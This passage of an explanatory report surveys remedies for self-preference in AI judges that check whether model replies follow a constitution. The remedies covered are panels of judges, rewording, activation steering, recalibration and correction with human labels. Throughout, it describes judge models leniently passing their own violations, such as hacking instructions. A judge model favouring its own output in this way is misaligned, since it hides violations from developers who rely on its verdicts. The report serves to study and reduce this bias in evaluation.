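| Correcting totals with human labels | Hundreds of human labels | Biology, mathematics and hospital diagnoses |

Only the first row involves harm, and the models in that row rated risk instead of applying a constitution. Berlin and Swanda's detailed rules cover harassment, hate speech and crime, but their study didn't measure self-preference. A developer that adopts one of these remedies for harm principles should therefore repeat the audit afterwards.

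### Changing what the judge sees

Judging in a new conversation should be the default, because Khullar and colleagues found that models are more lenient towards text in their own turn. But the rubric experiments showed that this doesn't remove self-preference altogether.

Leaving out the author's name is just as easy, but Wataoka and colleagues found self-preference in judges that had not been told which text was theirs. Rewording the answer does more to hide who wrote it, and replacing just two words with synonyms made judges more accurate when their own answer was the worse one. A heavier paraphrase might hide more, but it could also remove the violation. If it changes the name of a hacking app to "certain software", the judge may correctly pass the paraphrase while the user still sees the original, which names the app.

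Warning the judge about its bias doesn't seem to work. Barzdukas and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B that models tend to prefer their own outputs and asked it to stay aware of this. The warning corrected none of the votes that the researchers had classified as biased.

Breaking a verdict into parts has mixed results. In the rubric experiments, asking about one criterion at a time slightly increased self-preference. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for the judge to explain away a failure. Separate questions also cost more, because the developer sends the answer again for every criterion. On this evidence, the developer might as well give a self-judge all the criteria at once.

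Yang and colleagues had more success with a different way of splitting the judgment into parts. Their judge picks the better of two answers on each of five qualities: relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins on at least three wins overall. The idea is that a familiar style can sway an overall impression but has less influence on a specific question, such as which answer is more accurate.

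The researchers tried this on four models with high bias and report that the bias fell by 31.5 percent on average. Most of that drop came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9 percent. The other three must have improved by about 10 to 19 percent on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. The judges still recognised clearly better answers about as well as before. Asking them to reason before choosing sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

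Relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity are also the wrong qualities for judging whether a reply follows a constitution, because a reply with hacking instructions can have all of them. A developer would need to replace them with questions about the principle, such as which answer gives more practical help with a crime, and nobody has tested whether the bias would still fall.

### Panels from several model families

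A developer can use a panel of judges, so that if one favours its own text, the others can outvote it. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Cohere popularised this approach in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Across six datasets, they found that a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge. The panel also showed less bias towards its members' own outputs and cost less than a seventh as much.

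Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five newer models, each from a different family, that decided by majority vote. The next table shows the results on programs as the same self-preference ratios as before, where 1 means equal treatment.

| Model that wrote the program | Judging alone | Judged by the committee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
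| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The committee lowered the ratio significantly for every model except Qwen. On IFEval's simple instructions, it made no significant difference to any single member, though most ratios were already close to 1.

GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.18 can't be due entirely to self-preference. Its vote is one of five, so at least two other judges must also pass a faulty GPT-5 program before the committee accepts it. GPT-5's errors are probably harder to spot than other models', while Gemma's may be easier. The judges also make some of the same mistakes. On tests that every model had failed, where any pass was wrong, their verdicts matched more often than chance would predict.

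Shared mistakes limit how much a panel of judges can help. Suppose each of five judges misses 20 percent of violations and wrongly rejects 5 percent of compliant answers. The table compares a panel whose mistakes are all independent with one where all five judges miss the same 10 percent of violations and make their other mistakes independently.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Violations missed, independent judges | Violations missed, shared blind spots | Good answers rejected, independent judges |
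|---|---|---|---|
| One judge passes it | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| At least three of five pass it | 5.8% | 11% | 0.1% |
| All five pass it | 0.03% | 10% | 23% |

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) proposes the strictest of these rules, unanimous approval, for safety-minded uses, and studies it on database queries, where running the query shows whether it is right. Unanimity catches nearly all violations when the judges are independent. When they share blind spots, it catches only slightly more violations than a majority vote and still rejects almost a quarter of the good answers.

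It is less clear which judges belong on a panel. Pombal and colleagues say that accurate judges matter most for reducing self-preference, and that variety of model families matters less. However, their supporting analysis predicts the average bias of the members judging alone, not the bias of the panel's vote, so it doesn't show which panels work best. In that analysis, groups of more accurate judges also had more self-preference.

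A developer can leave models from the generator's family off the judging panel at no extra cost. When Pombal and colleagues removed GPT-oss-120B from their reference panel for medical answers, GPT-5's measured self-preference rose from 1.54 to about 1.67, because the vote of a model from the same family had been masking some of the bias.

### Recalibrating a judge towards the consensus

A panel needs several verdicts on every answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, tried to teach a correction from a panel's verdicts and then apply it to single judges. Ten models answered 500 difficult prompts and judged one another's answers in pairs. The researchers converted each judge's choices into Elo ratings, with this update after each comparison:

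new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

K is usually fixed, but here a small neural network sets it for each comparison and replaces the plain win or loss with a softer score. The network's inputs are how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same prompt. It can learn to give a vote less weight when the judge picked the answer that more closely resembles its own. Training brings each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten judges and uses no human labels.

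They then applied the network to 100 new prompts with human ratings. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones rose from 0.651 to 0.812. Before the correction, some judges rated themselves as much as 56 percent higher than the other judges did. Afterwards, no judge rated itself more than 4 percent higher.

Averaging the ten judges' original ratings did even better, with a correlation of 0.89. So a developer that can run all ten judges is better off averaging their ratings. The trained correction makes sense only if the developer plans to use one judge many times afterwards.

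Agreement between judges is a poor goal in itself, as another test shows. When the researchers hid the judge's own answer from the network, the ten judges agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, lower than with no correction. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the method may reinforce a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for long answers. The correction applies to ratings of whole models, and the researchers didn't test whether it makes individual verdicts more accurate.

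### Steering the judge from inside

Barzdukas and colleagues tried to remove the bias by changing the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model reads text. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B when it gave biased verdicts and when it gave unbiased ones, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model judges should push it towards unbiased verdicts. They also tried a version that learns what to add by trial and error.

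Both versions reversed up to 97 percent of the votes classified as biased. Ordinary fine-tuning on the panel's verdicts reversed only 49 percent. But steering also reversed many correct votes. The next table shows what this would mean for 100 verdicts, of which 15 wrongly favour the judge, 60 rightly favour it and 25 rightly favour the other model. (The mix is invented, but it is consistent with the rates of human agreement in the study.)

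| Method, with authorship hidden | Wrong votes corrected, out of 15 | Right votes spoiled, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by averages | 15 | 58 |
| Steering by trial and error | 15 | 41 |
| Fine-tuning | 7 | 9 |

Steering by averages reversed 87 percent of the judge's justified votes for itself, so it seems to have made the judge vote against its own summaries regardless of quality. Fine-tuning did much less damage, but the researchers seem to have trained and tested on the same examples, which would make its results look better than they are. The panel's labels were also least reliable for the votes that steering was supposed to fix. Steering is therefore not ready to use as a remedy, and it isn't possible with a commercial judge whose weights are secret.

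### Correcting the total with human labels

A developer that only wants to know how often its model complies can leave the bias in place and subtract it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to measure a judge's error rates on a small set of answers that people have also labelled. Let q₁ be the share of compliant answers that the judge passes and q₀ the share of violations that it catches. The standard correction is then

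true compliance = (judge's pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 97 percent of compliant answers, 18 percent of its own violations and 12 percent of another model's. Both models actually comply 60 percent of the time. The right-hand column shows the result if the developer measures q₀ only on the other model's answers and uses that value for both models.

| Model | Judge's raw pass rate | Corrected with the model's own error rates | Corrected with the other model's error rates |
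|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 65.4% | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| Another model | 63.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Using separate error rates for each model removes the self-preference from the totals, whereas sharing them slightly increases the judge's undeserved lead, from 2.4 to 2.8 points, even though the result looks corrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that developers should not share error rates across models by default and need to justify doing so. In its biology example, the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones for one of two models, and several correction methods confidently ranked the worse model first.

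The answers from the audit can supply q₀, but q₁ also requires a sample of compliant answers. If people have labelled 200 of the judge's own violations, uncertainty about q₀ alone leaves a margin of about 2.7 percentage points either way on the 60 percent. The theorem by Dorner and colleagues limits how much human labelling a judge can save, so a developer may still need many labels to evaluate a very good generator.

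*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) combines a panel of model judges with a correction to their scores. Scoring ten models on 300 patient records, with four scores for each, was too much work for doctors, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 score every output. They withheld which model had produced each output and averaged the judges' scores. They then compared these scores with 300 from expert panels, found that the judges were consistently stricter than the experts, and used the expert scores to calibrate the remaining model scores.

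Correction fixes an average without identifying which verdicts were wrong. A developer can therefore use it to report how well a model behaves, but not to correct individual training labels.

### What companies do in practice

Cisco uses models from several companies to test its written rules. When the models disagree about how to label a conversation, an AI tool traces the disagreement to a section of the rules and drafts an amendment. A person accepts, changes or rejects the amendment. The models then label the same conversations again. Berlin and Swanda insist on models from different companies because related models may agree only because they share a bias. Berlin and Swanda also don't settle disagreements by a vote, because they treat them as signs that a rule is incomplete.

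Some AI developers have also compared their own judges with competitors'. When researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere tested OpenAI's Model Spec, they used a judge from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Zhang and colleagues, who include researchers at Zhipu AI, reported a bias in Zhipu's own model. GLM-4-Flash gave itself a win rate about 90 percent higher than the average that other judges gave it, while GPT-4o rated itself 38 percent lower than other judges did.

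In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings. A constant tendency to give Claude too much credit can't explain most of the rise, because it would have pushed February's figure above 1 percent too. A change in the rating model or in the kind of work it rated could have contributed, and having one outside judge rate a sample from both months would help test that.
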